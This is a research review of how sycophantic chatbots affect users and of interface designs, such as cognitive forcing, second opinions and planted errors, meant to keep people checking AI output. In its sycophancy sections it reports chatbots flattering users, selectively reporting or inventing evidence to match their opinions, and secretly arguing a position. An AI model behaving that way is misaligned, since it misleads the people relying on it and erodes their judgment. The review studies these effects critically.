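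Of the measures taken after each conversation, only feeling understood rose over the three weeks. It rose faster with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one, even though the chatbots kept no memory between sessions.

The experiment is therefore some evidence of drift, but in people's feelings about the chatbot rather than in their judgment. A friend who would have told someone they were wrong can't do so if that person never asks. The researchers measured how inclined people were to seek advice, though, and did not report that anyone's decisions got worse. They also chose topics on which uncritical support could be harmful, so effects in everyday use may be smaller.

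When another 500 people tried all three chatbots, 54.6% preferred to continue with the sycophantic one. These people were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. But people in Conlon and Schwardmann's decision experiment found an extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than an ordinary one. Users may want only a limited amount of agreement, or they may want less of it when allocating investments than when talking about a friend.

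### Long conversations and stored memory

A chatbot could agree more with someone the longer they use it, either because the user keeps pressing a point or because the chatbot has more information about the user's views.

Repeated pressure makes chatbots more likely to agree with users. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), all three models tested abandoned more right answers when a user stated a wrong opinion over several rounds than when the user did so in a single round. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) reports sycophancy on medical questions in about 2–3% of single exchanges and 6–9% of longer ones. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) followed 289 conversations with simulated users over five turns. In 26.6% of them, the model started out neutral or refused to take a position, then ended up agreeing with the claim under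 discussion.

Length alone does not seem to be the cause. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models more than 3,000 messages that invited unwarranted agreement, and varied what came before each message.

| What came before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A long conversation about science, maths and coding | −1.5 |
| A long conversation containing personal material | +1.7 to +2.6 |
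| A one-paragraph profile of the user, then the long technical conversation | +2.4 |
| The profile alone | +7.0 |

The personal conversation increased agreement even when it came from a different user. The profile alone increased agreement in every model, from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points in GPT-4o Mini. All the users and profiles were synthetic.

Jain, Park and colleagues used real conversations from 38 students, who each asked a chatbot an average of about 90 everyday questions over two weeks. The researchers then gave five models either a student's full history or a short memory profile drawn from it, and asked for advice on the forum stories. Profiles raised the rate of agreement by 45 percentage points in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 in GPT-4.1 Mini. Full histories raised it by only 12, 2 and 4 points, respectively. In Llama 4 Scout, only full histories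 had an effect, and GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with either.

The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which may account for part of their effect. But *Recalling Too Well* (2026) also found more sycophancy with memory systems than with plain chat histories, and traced much of it to the step that extracts what to remember. A summary may keep the user's opinions and lose the discussion that cast doubt on them. OpenAI reported that memory in its own product sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence of a general increase.

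These experiments compare a model's answers with and without a given context, so they do not show whether a particular person's chatbot agrees with them more in the third month of use than in the first.

### How a rational user can be misled

Reports of people who came to believe outlandish things after long chatbot conversations led Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, to ask whether this requires careless thinking. They modelled an ideal Bayesian user, who revises beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes. Each round of conversation has four steps:

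1. The user states an opinion on a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are dangerous. A user who is 60% sure that they are says so 60% of the time.
2. The chatbot looks at two new pieces of evidence, such as the day's headlines.
3. The chatbot reports one of them. If it is impartial, it picks at random. If it is sycophantic, it picks whatever best supports the opinion the user has just stated, and in one version it may make something up.
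4. The user updates, assuming that the chatbot picked at random.

Suppose vaccines are in fact safe. With the paper's settings, a report has a 40% chance of being alarming if vaccines are safe and a 60% chance if they are dangerous. Each alarming report therefore multiplies the user's odds that vaccines are dangerous by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each reassuring report divides them by 1.5. A user who initially sees a 50% chance that vaccines are dangerous moves to 60% after one alarming report and 69% after two.

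Now suppose that the chatbot never lies but always picks the more agreeable headline. If the user says that vaccines are dangerous, the chatbot can report an alarming headline unless both are reassuring, so it does so 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the time. If the user says that vaccines are safe, it reports an alarming headline only when both are alarming, or 0.4² = 16% of the time. For a user who believes with probability *b* that vaccines are dangerous, the chance that the next report is alarming is:

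0.64*b* + 0.16(1 − *b*)

| Alarming reports minus reassuring ones so far | User's belief that vaccines are dangerous | Chance that the next report is alarming |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% |
| 1 | 60% | 45% |
| 2 | 69% | 49% |
| 3 | 77% | 53% |
| 6 | 92% | 60% |
| 12 | 99% | 64% |

With an impartial chatbot, the last column would stay at 40%, and the evidence would usually bring the user back toward the truth. With the sycophantic one, a user who is more than about 71% sure that vaccines are dangerous will hear more alarming than reassuring news, all of it true. A few unlucky headlines at the start can be enough to push a user past that level. If the conversation continued indefinitely, about 15% of users would at some point become 99% sure of the falsehood, compared with less than 1% of those with an impartial chatbot.

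Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy. False certainty became more common even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic. When every reply was sycophantic and the chatbot could invent evidence, half of the simulated users became convinced of a falsehood. Warning users that the chatbot might be sycophantic greatly reduced false certainty but did not eliminate it. Warned users were misled more by a chatbot that selected true facts than by one that made things up, probably because selection is harder to detect.

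The result depends on several assumptions. The user has no source of evidence except the chatbot and keeps returning to the same question. Each piece of evidence is weak, so no single fact settles the question. A user who has not been warned also overlooks how the chatbot chose what to report, a mistake related to correlation neglect. Asking a well-informed friend, or reading one good review of vaccine safety, could break the loop.

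Conlon and Schwardmann's participants did better than this model might suggest. Their ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it, but it still brought people with opposite leanings closer together. A more sycophantic version weakened this effect but did not leave people further apart than they were with no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and discount it. Participants had only a short conversation about each decision, so the experiment does not rule out a slow spiral over a hundred rounds.

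### Eight weeks of hidden argument

If people became uncritical of a chatbot after using it for a long time, it should be able to change their minds gradually. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this with 3,160 registered voters. Participants used a custom-built chatbot for four weeks, and their trust in it rose slightly. For the next eight weeks, some of them used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally.

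Eight weeks of this shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point of support for a specific proposal. A single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade people shifted it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the hidden effect grew.

The effect was small partly because the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never encountered it, even after the researchers added features to prompt talk about the economy. Rarity doesn't fully explain the result, though, because the estimated effect on people who encountered the arguments was still only 0.068 standard deviations. The mentions were brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open version. Participants also rated the arguing chatbot as slightly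 more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

This is good evidence against the idea that months of ordinary use leave people open to whatever a chatbot slips into the conversation. It is weaker evidence about sycophancy, because the chatbot was arguing against its users. A sycophantic chatbot agrees with opinions that users raise themselves, so it does not need to find a chance to bring them up. People are also less likely to find fault with a chatbot that agrees with them.

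### Less sycophantic models

Chatbots can become less sycophantic from one version to the next. Anthropic identified the kinds of pushback that led Claude to give in during conversations about relationships, and used them to create artificial conversations. Claude then wrote answers to these, and a second copy of Claude graded the answers for use in training. The company tested the resulting models by having them write the next reply in real conversations where earlier versions had been sycophantic. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6, and it also improved on other kinds of personal guidance.

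Anthropic acknowledges that it changed many things between the two models, so it can't say how much of the improvement came from the new training. Also, an AI did the grading. In an independent test of the wider market, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies. They found no tendency for newer models to be more sycophantic, so competition for users does not seem to be making chatbots steadily more flattering. But the average model was still about as sycophantic as the one in their experiment.

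### From personal advice to checkable work

Someone deciding whether to end a friendship has no known correct answer to check against, and the main protection against a one-sided view is other people's opinions. The three-week experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether an agreeable AI would make a claims clerk less accurate. Its participants wanted support as well as advice, while the clerk mainly needs to know whether the policy covers the damage.

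Two experiments show that a chatbot's agreement can also do harm on tasks with right answers. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, asked 557 people to work out a rule that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed. The rule was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, people stated their best guess and a chatbot showed them another example. If someone guessed "increases by 2", the sequence 8, 10, 12 would fit the guess and teach them nothing, while 2, 8, 14 would show that the guess was wrong.

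| How the chatbot chose its examples | People who found the rule |
|---|---|
| At random from a list of even-number sequences | 29.5% |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% |
| Told to be agreeable, with no instruction about examples | 11.8% |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% |
| No special instruction (GPT-5.1) | 5.9% |

The chatbot with no special instruction did no better than the one told to confirm people's guesses, and it also left people more confident. In the three-week experiment, by contrast, agreement did not raise certainty. A likely reason for the difference is that each matching example looked like new evidence for the guess, whereas the personal conversations offered mostly support. Flattery seems to matter less here than the choice of examples, since the chatbot told to be agreeable did no worse than the ordinary one. The task took about five minutes, and more people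 dropped out of the random-example group than any other, which may have inflated that group's score.

*Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) studied novices who used a chatbot to find faults in machine-learning code. Those with a highly sycophantic chatbot relied on it too much and did worse, and most participants did not notice the sycophancy. The chatbot reinforced the novices' misconceptions and the novices accepted its bad advice, so neither corrected the other.

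Unlike personal advice, work with checkable answers can produce outside evidence that both the person and the chatbot are wrong, such as a program crashing or a customer successfully appealing a refused claim. This breaks the Bayesian model's assumption that all evidence comes through the chatbot, but only if the evidence arrives and someone looks at it. The number-rule players never learned whether they were right, and many workplaces give similarly little feedback. For example, a customer is unlikely to tell an insurer that it wrongly paid a claim.

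## Interfaces that prompt people to question the AI

When feedback is scarce, people have few reminders to check the AI. Designers have tried building reminders into the interface, for example by delaying the AI's answer or showing an opposing opinion. Several of these designs make people follow the AI less when it is wrong, but often also when it is right. Researchers have mostly tested the designs on people using them for the first time.

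### Deciding first, waiting or asking

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three kinds of cognitive forcing on 199 online workers. The workers saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals. The forcing designs worked as follows:

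- People decided first, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer.
- People waited 30 seconds for the suggestion while a message said that the AI was processing the image.
- People saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

Other workers saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, or had no AI. The table shows how often people chose the right ingredient to remove. (The middle column is an estimate from the other two and the AI's 75% accuracy.)

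| | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct when the AI was right | Correct on all meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | about 40% | 42% |
| Immediate suggestion | 8% | about 72% | 56% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% | about 67% | 57% |

Forcing raised the catch rate from 8% to 27%. Overreliance, the rate at which people chose the AI's wrong ingredient, fell from 64% to 48%. The remaining answers were people's own mistakes. But the false override rate seems to have risen from about 28% to 33%, and because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, this cancelled most of the gain. Both groups scored far below the AI alone. On the meals the AI got wrong, people working without it were right 49% of the time, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong suggestions. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly.

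People rated the forcing designs as more complex. They also trusted and liked them slightly less on average, though those differences could be due to chance. Across all the designs with AI, people who liked and trusted their design more did worse when the AI was wrong. A company that chose its interface by user ratings might therefore pick one with which users catch fewer of the AI's errors.

Buçinca and colleagues also asked whether forcing helped everyone equally. They split people by *need for cognition*, which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. The catch rate rose by similar amounts in both groups, from 8% to 29% among people high in it and from 9% to 26% among people low in it. The evidence for unequal benefit comes from a stricter measure, which also required the best replacement ingredient. On that measure, only the high group improved significantly, from 2% to 11%. The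 high group also trusted and liked the forcing designs significantly less than immediate suggestions, while the low group's ratings did not change significantly.

The session took 15 minutes on average, and each person saw only 13 meals with a given design, so the experiment shows how people react to forcing when it is new. The delay could also matter more in a job. A clerk who handled 200 claims a day and waited 30 seconds for each suggestion would lose 100 minutes a day.

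Answering before seeing the AI's suggestion may not be enough to make people keep a correct answer. In Chen, Luo and Sra's *Engaging with AI* (2025), 108 people each answered 20 questions about meal planning for diabetes, each time giving their own answer before they saw the AI's. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, they abandoned 94 of the 203 answers they had first got right. The clinicians whose results Campagner and colleagues reanalysed also made a diagnosis first, but they mostly erred by resisting good advice. Expertise may explain the difference, since clinicians have more reason to trust their first answers.

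Chen and colleagues also tested an interface in which the AI asked questions to make people reflect on its suggestion. It did not significantly improve accuracy, but only 18 people used it, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

### The price of a check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people decide whether to check an AI's answer by weighing the effort of checking against what they expect to gain from it. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes an analysis of more than 100 studies that found people prefer to avoid mental effort across a large range of tasks.

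Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this account in five studies with 731 people, who had to choose which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit. In most of the studies, it was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw its proposed route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

The highlighted route made no clear difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in large mazes, where solving the puzzle alone took much more effort. Written directions ("left, up, right") were no better than no explanation, presumably because following them on the maze was hard work. Overreliance fell to zero in a version that coloured the route blue after it crossed a wall, although only 15 people saw that version.

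As expected, 114 people also overrelied less on the AI when each correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned 1 cent. If the AI is wrong on one maze in four and a careful check always finds the right exit, checking adds an average of 12.5 cents per maze at the higher rate and a quarter of a cent at the lower one. In another study, people gave up about 2 cents more per maze to get highlighted routes than to get written directions.

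The same reasoning suggests why people might check less as AI improves. If the AI were wrong on only one maze in 50, a perfect check would be worth 1 cent even with the 50-cent bonus. To keep people checking, an employer would have to raise the stakes or make each check much easier.

Designers can make relying on the AI harder or make checking it easier. Cognitive forcing does the first, which Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest is why it works. Unlike a delay before every answer, easier checking helps people tell which answers are wrong, so it can raise the catch rate without also raising the false override rate. The evidence-only display that helped DeepMind's fact-checkers made checking easier, because reading a selected quotation is quicker than searching for one. A 2024 Microsoft review of about 50 papers also lists explanations designed for verification among the methods that reduced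 overreliance on generative AI, along with AI self-critiques and first-person expressions of uncertainty.

The maze studies tested explanations under favourable conditions. The highlighted route contained everything needed to check the answer, whereas an AI's reasons for refusing a claim may be incomplete or wrong. The blue line is even less realistic, because software that could locate the AI's error could also correct it. The fact-checkers still overrelied on the AI's reasoning and verdicts when offered a bonus.

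The studies were also not designed to detect drift or underreliance. The planned measures covered only overreliance, though accuracy rose in the large mazes, which suggests that people did not reject many more right answers. Sessions lasted about 20 minutes, and after the practice rounds the researchers withheld feedback so that people's opinion of the AI would not change. In a real job that opinion would change, which could alter how much checking seems worthwhile.

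### A second opinion beside the AI's

In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) tested the effect of adding a second opinion to AI advice in three experiments with 428, 516 and 336 online workers. Each person judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with help from an AI that was right on 15 of them. Some also saw another worker's judgment of each review.

The researchers chose these other workers by how often they agreed with the AI. In the first experiment, second opinions from the workers who agreed with the AI most often lowered overreliance by 12 percentage points and raised underreliance by 6. Because each review had only two possible labels, the catch rate therefore rose by 12 points and the false override rate by 6.

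The joint-accuracy formula shows when such a trade is worthwhile. The table applies it to the changes that Lu et al. and Buçinca et al. measured, on the assumption that each rate would change by the same amount whatever the AI's accuracy.

| Design | Change in catch rate | Change in false override rate | Effect on accuracy if the AI is right on 60% | On 75% | On 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive forcing instead of an immediate suggestion | +19 points | about +5 points | +4.6 | +1.0 | −2.6 |
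| A second opinion that usually agrees with the AI | +12 points | +6 points | +1.1 | −1.6 | −4.3 |

Both designs affected overreliance more than underreliance, and both would still make decisions worse with a very accurate AI. An organisation might accept this if the AI's errors do much more harm than the person's. The AI was 75% accurate in both experiments, and at that level neither design changed overall accuracy significantly.

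More accurate second opinions might work better. The agreement rates that Lu and colleagues report imply that the workers who agreed with the AI most often were right on about 72% of the reviews, those in the middle on 52%, and those who agreed least on only 42%, which is worse than guessing. Yet the opinions that agreed least with the AI reduced overreliance the most. When a second opinion contradicted the AI, people followed the AI less, whether or not the AI was correct. They seem to have taken disagreement as a sign that the AI was unreliable without working out who was right.

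They had little time to work it out. Each review was almost 300 words long, and the median participant in the first experiment finished in just under three minutes. Reading every review in full would have meant reading about 2,000 words a minute, so most people cannot have done it. The results may apply more to people labelling text in a hurry than to an investor or a doctor who wants another view.

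In the second experiment, the researchers told some people that the second opinion came from another AI, which made no significant difference. In two of the four groups with second opinions, accuracy was significantly lower than without them.

In the third, people saw a second opinion only if they asked for one, and only about one in three ever did. Having the option still raised underreliance and did not significantly reduce overreliance. Results were better among 31 people who had asked at least once and whose available second opinions usually agreed with the AI. Their overreliance was 47%, compared with 61% among matched people who had no such option, and their underreliance was not significantly higher. Lu and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and people who choose to ask may be more careful in ways that matching on age or education does not account for.

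Second opinions that mostly disagreed with the AI made people slower and more doubtful. The researchers did not test whether participants would keep consulting second opinions or start ignoring them after a few weeks.

### Devil's advocates in groups

A group may agree on a wrong answer because nobody wants to object. One traditional remedy is to appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the favoured option. According to *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), this encourages discussion, but the objections lack authenticity and the advocate risks losing the group's acceptance.

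In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) used a language model as the devil's advocate. According to *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025), the model argued against either the AI's recommendation or the group's majority opinion. A language model has no standing in the group to lose, which removes one drawback of giving the role to a person. People may still discount its objections because it was assigned to make them.

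The advocate can prevent different errors depending on whether it argues against the AI's recommendation or the majority's view. Arguing against the recommendation always pushes the group to doubt the AI. If the AI is right in 90% of cases, nine out of ten objections support a wrong conclusion. A more persuasive model would not necessarily help, because it might also argue better for wrong conclusions. An advocate that argues against the majority can still question advice the group has accepted, but it also defends good advice the group has rejected.

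Designers can also restrict what the advocate says. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), groups choose the best applicant for a position. The model is instructed to state the current consensus, pick a rival candidate and give strong reasons for that candidate in no more than 75 words. It must not invent attributes or say which matter most. An advocate like this mainly brings up facts the group has neglected and leaves the group to judge their importance.

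Other designs are meant to protect real dissent. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) compares a model that produces counterarguments with one that mediates for members who disagree with a more powerful majority. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* examines whether people feel safe to speak, whether they express their opinions and how satisfied they are. These outcomes matter for sustaining disagreement, but they don't show whether a group catches more of an AI's mistakes. A single meeting also can't show whether members would still listen to an automatic objector after fifty meetings.

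### Explanations that depend on the user's trust

Designs that always encourage doubt do not suit people who already doubt the AI too much. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) therefore changed what the AI showed based on how much the user trusted it at that moment.

Ordinary adults answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. Each condition had 30 adults or 20 doctors. Everyone made 30 decisions in one session. For each decision, they answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, and gave a final answer. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

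When the interface had no special design, doctors' trust in the AI strongly predicted how they handled disagreements with it. Doctors with high trust accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when trust was lower. Doctors with low trust rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% when trust was higher.

In the adaptive version, when people rated their trust below 5, the AI added a short explanation supporting its next answer. When they rated it above 8, the AI added reasons the answer might be wrong. The supporting explanations reduced underreliance and the counter-explanations reduced overreliance, and neither caused an equal increase in the opposite error. Giving people the same explanations every time worked less well, and always showing supporting explanations made doctors less accurate.

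Srinivasan and Thomason repeated the science test with Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B model in place of the simulated AI. The model answered each question ten times, and its most common answer became its advice. When trust was high, people also saw the reasoning from an attempt that reached the other answer, if there was one. The table covers only cases where a person's first answer differed from the model's.

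| | Ordinary advice | Adaptive advice |
|---|---|---|
| Underreliance when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Overreliance when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Accuracy when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

This is the most promising result among the designs discussed here, because both kinds of error fell. But the adaptive advice may itself have changed people's trust, so the people who reported high or low trust with it may have differed from those who did so without it. The groups were also small.

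Part of the benefit may have come from slowing people down, since they had to wait 15 seconds after a supporting explanation appeared before they could answer. In a separate test, a 10-second pause after the advice reduced overreliance when trust was high, even without an explanation. A message saying "AI is thinking..." did not reduce underreliance when trust was low.

The method would be hard to use at work because it had people report their trust after every decision and always showed them the right answer. An insurance clerk, for example, seldom learns the right answer. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the record of each session instead, but their best estimate correlated with the reported trust at only about 0.5. They also warn that a system that tracks trust could be used to manipulate people, and recommend telling users about the tracking.

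### Agents that ask first or argue both sides

Most of these experiments used questions with one right answer. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out that a language model's output can be partly correct or a matter of opinion, which makes overreliance harder to measure. An agent that plans a data analysis produces a lot of output like this.

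One proposal is for the AI to ask for the user's view before it gives advice. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* describes a version called Deliberative AI, in which the person and the AI each state their position, then discuss their differences until the person decides. In the coin-flip trial by Herdagdelen and colleagues, the coding agent usually gave its opinion before the analyst took a position. Asking first would have revealed what the analysts thought, and might have led them to consider choices they otherwise let pass.

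Asking analysts for their view first might not have reduced the agent's influence much, since those who had already taken a side still switched more often than not when the agent disagreed. It could also make sycophancy worse, because it gives the model an opinion to agree with. An interface could avoid this by recording the user's view but withholding it from the model until the model has given its own answer.

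Another proposal is for the AI to give the strongest case for each option. This could have helped the analysts in the coin-flip trial, but the debate display in DeepMind's fact-checking study, which also gave people both cases, neither helped nor harmed them. The Llama test had better results when people answered first and saw the opposing argument only if their trust was high. But its questions had just two possible answers, both written on the screen. An agent planning an analysis would first have to recognise that a choice existed, and then present the alternative fairly.

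Researchers could test both designs by repeating the coin-flip trial with and without them, to see whether they reduce the agent's influence. They would also need to repeat the test with regular users, who might start to answer "no preference" or skip the opposing case to save time.

### When the prompts become familiar

These experiments measured each effect on reliance in a single session, so none of them shows that a design keeps people checking. The cost-benefit account gives some reasons to expect the effects to weaken. A clerk who has to wait 30 seconds can learn to answer email in the meantime. Someone who must decide first can enter a quick guess and then copy the AI. If people always press the button that reveals the AI's answer, it just adds a click.

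Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people looked less closely at counter-explanations when these appeared with every answer, though they did not measure how closely people read. If they are right, the effect may begin to wear off within 30 decisions. Anthropic describes a similar problem, approval fatigue, among users of its coding agent.

Showing prompts less often might help. Buçinca and colleagues recommend saving the strongest forms of forcing for the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision, which would also save time and annoy people less. But the system would have to predict which cases those are, and confidence-based routing often failed at a similar task. An AI's confident errors would trigger no prompt, and people might come to take the lack of a prompt as a sign that the answer was safe.

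The effects could also grow. People who have to decide first on every case keep practising the skill they need to catch errors, which might keep them from losing it even if the prompt no longer makes them think harder. An employer could test this by assigning some staff to the new design and others to the ordinary one, then measuring both groups' catch rates and false override rates in the first week and again months later. Measuring the catch rate requires cases where the AI is known to be wrong, which may mean planting errors in the work.

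## Baggage screeners, pilots and learners

Airports already plant errors in routine work by inserting images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags, and they record whether security officers notice them. Regulators encourage pilots to fly by hand so that they still can when the automation fails. Both programmes try to keep people able to catch the rare failures of systems that usually work. Experiments with students and programmers raise the related problem that people who start out with AI may never learn to check its work.

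### Why people miss rare targets

Hardly anyone packs a bomb, so the right answer for a baggage screener is nearly always "no threat". When threats are this rare, people miss a larger share of them. This is the *rare-target effect*, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), using displays somewhat like X-rayed luggage. People missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

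Total misses still fell, from about 35 per 1,000 displays to 3, because there were far fewer targets to miss. Likewise, a more accurate AI could lower its reviewer's catch rate even as fewer errors got through. The catch rate might also drop as soon as the AI improved, without the reviewer becoming lazier over time.

Wolfe and colleagues suggested that people who keep answering "no" give up each search sooner. But Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), found that many people had seen the target. They asked 20 young adults to look for tools among pictures of toys, birds and clothing, and let half of the participants press a key to reverse their previous answer.

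| Displays containing a tool | Missed, no corrections allowed | Missed, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

When participants could correct their answers, the remaining differences may have been due to chance. They had apparently noticed many of the tools just after pressing "absent" out of habit. An undo button is a simple remedy for such mistakes, but it may help only with very fast work. The participants took under three seconds per display, while radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray.

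However, rarity can also increase misses in slower, expert work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%. The later session also differed from clinical work in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

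Inattention is another possible cause. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked how often 60 people's minds wandered as they searched for rare or common targets. They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

How often each kind of target appears affects detection, as does how often targets appear overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening game with 78 forbidden items. Players found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Similarly, a reviewer may learn to spot an AI's usual mistakes and still miss its unusual ones.

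### Fictional weapons in real bags

*Threat image projection* makes threats less rare by merging a stored X-ray of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. Screeners learn at once whether they caught the fictional threat, and the system records each screener's hit rate, which is the share of these threats they catch. Screeners at many European airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to work (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

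The best evidence that planted targets help comes from simple laboratory tasks. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for the rare-target effect, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. For someone reviewing a very accurate AI, even a small rise in the false override rate could cancel the gain.

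Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had better results. They asked students to find a letter T among shapes like an L, and scattered extra displays containing a T through the task. Students then found more of the ordinary targets, with no increase in false alarms. (False alarms were very rare throughout, so the task may have been too easy to reveal a cost.)

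In later experiments, students looked for either a T or an O, and the researchers varied how often they planted each. When every planted target was a T, students got better at finding Ts but not Os, and the reverse happened when every planted target was an O. Eye tracking showed that they improved because they looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often, not because they inspected more of the display.

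In the last experiment, planted targets raised the share of ordinary targets that students found from 68.7% to 74.4%. The improvement did not depend on feedback, which suggests that planted targets helped mainly by making targets seem more common. Becker and colleagues still recommend feedback, because without it, a planted target that someone misses cannot change their impression of how common targets are.

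There is less public evidence from airports. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports using threat image projection detected more threats than airports without it, and screeners found the work more engaging. But airports that adopt the system may differ in other ways, and governments keep much of the performance data secret. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that planting extra cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image.

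### What a high score can hide

A planted weapon can look fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 projected images from their airport, and the screeners judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scenario. For example, a bomb might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would leave it. The screeners found such problems in 65% of images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with bags.

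If screeners learn to spot bad editing, their scores no longer show whether they would spot a bomb. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) measured how much this mattered in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* by testing 83 other screeners on the same images. Threats that lay at an odd angle to the other items were easier to find, but threats that seemed to pass through objects were not. The researchers estimate that removing the odd angles would raise the airport's miss rate from 11.7% to just 12.8%. They did not estimate the effect of unrealistic scenarios.

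Screeners also score far better on projected images than they have in some undercover tests. The average hit rate at this European airport was 88%, while *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a 2015 news report of a miss rate of up to 95% in undercover tests of baggage screeners in the United States. The comparison is rough because the tests took place in different countries and undercover testers can hide items on their bodies as well as in bags. But it shows why an organisation shouldn't rely on a single measure of vigilance.

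Scores are also of little use if nobody examines them. *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), found that American airports had submitted incomplete threat image projection data in every year from 2009 to 2014. The Transportation Security Administration had not analysed the data it had for national trends. The agency had also found that earlier results from one of its undercover programmes were unreliable and probably made screeners look better than they were. GAO later recorded that the agency had acted on the report's recommendation to collect complete data.

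### The flying skills that pilots keep

Airline pilots practise doing the whole task without automation, which planted errors alone do not require people to do. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested which skills needed that practice most. They put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and varied how much automation they could use.

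The pilots could mostly still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. Without automation, they made more frequent and serious mistakes in tracking the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding the next navigational step and recognising failed instruments.

Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these mental tasks. Supervising a machine may therefore preserve some skill if the supervisor keeps following what it does. The evidence is limited because the study was small and did not test the pilots before they began using automation. The researchers inferred which skills had faded from which ones were weak.

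Regulators have focused their advice on manual flying. In a 2013 safety alert, the US Federal Aviation Administration warned that continuous use of automated flight systems does not reinforce manual skills and could weaken a pilot's ability to recover an aircraft quickly. It encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually in suitable conditions, such as when workload was low. The European Aviation Safety Agency issued similar advice the same year.

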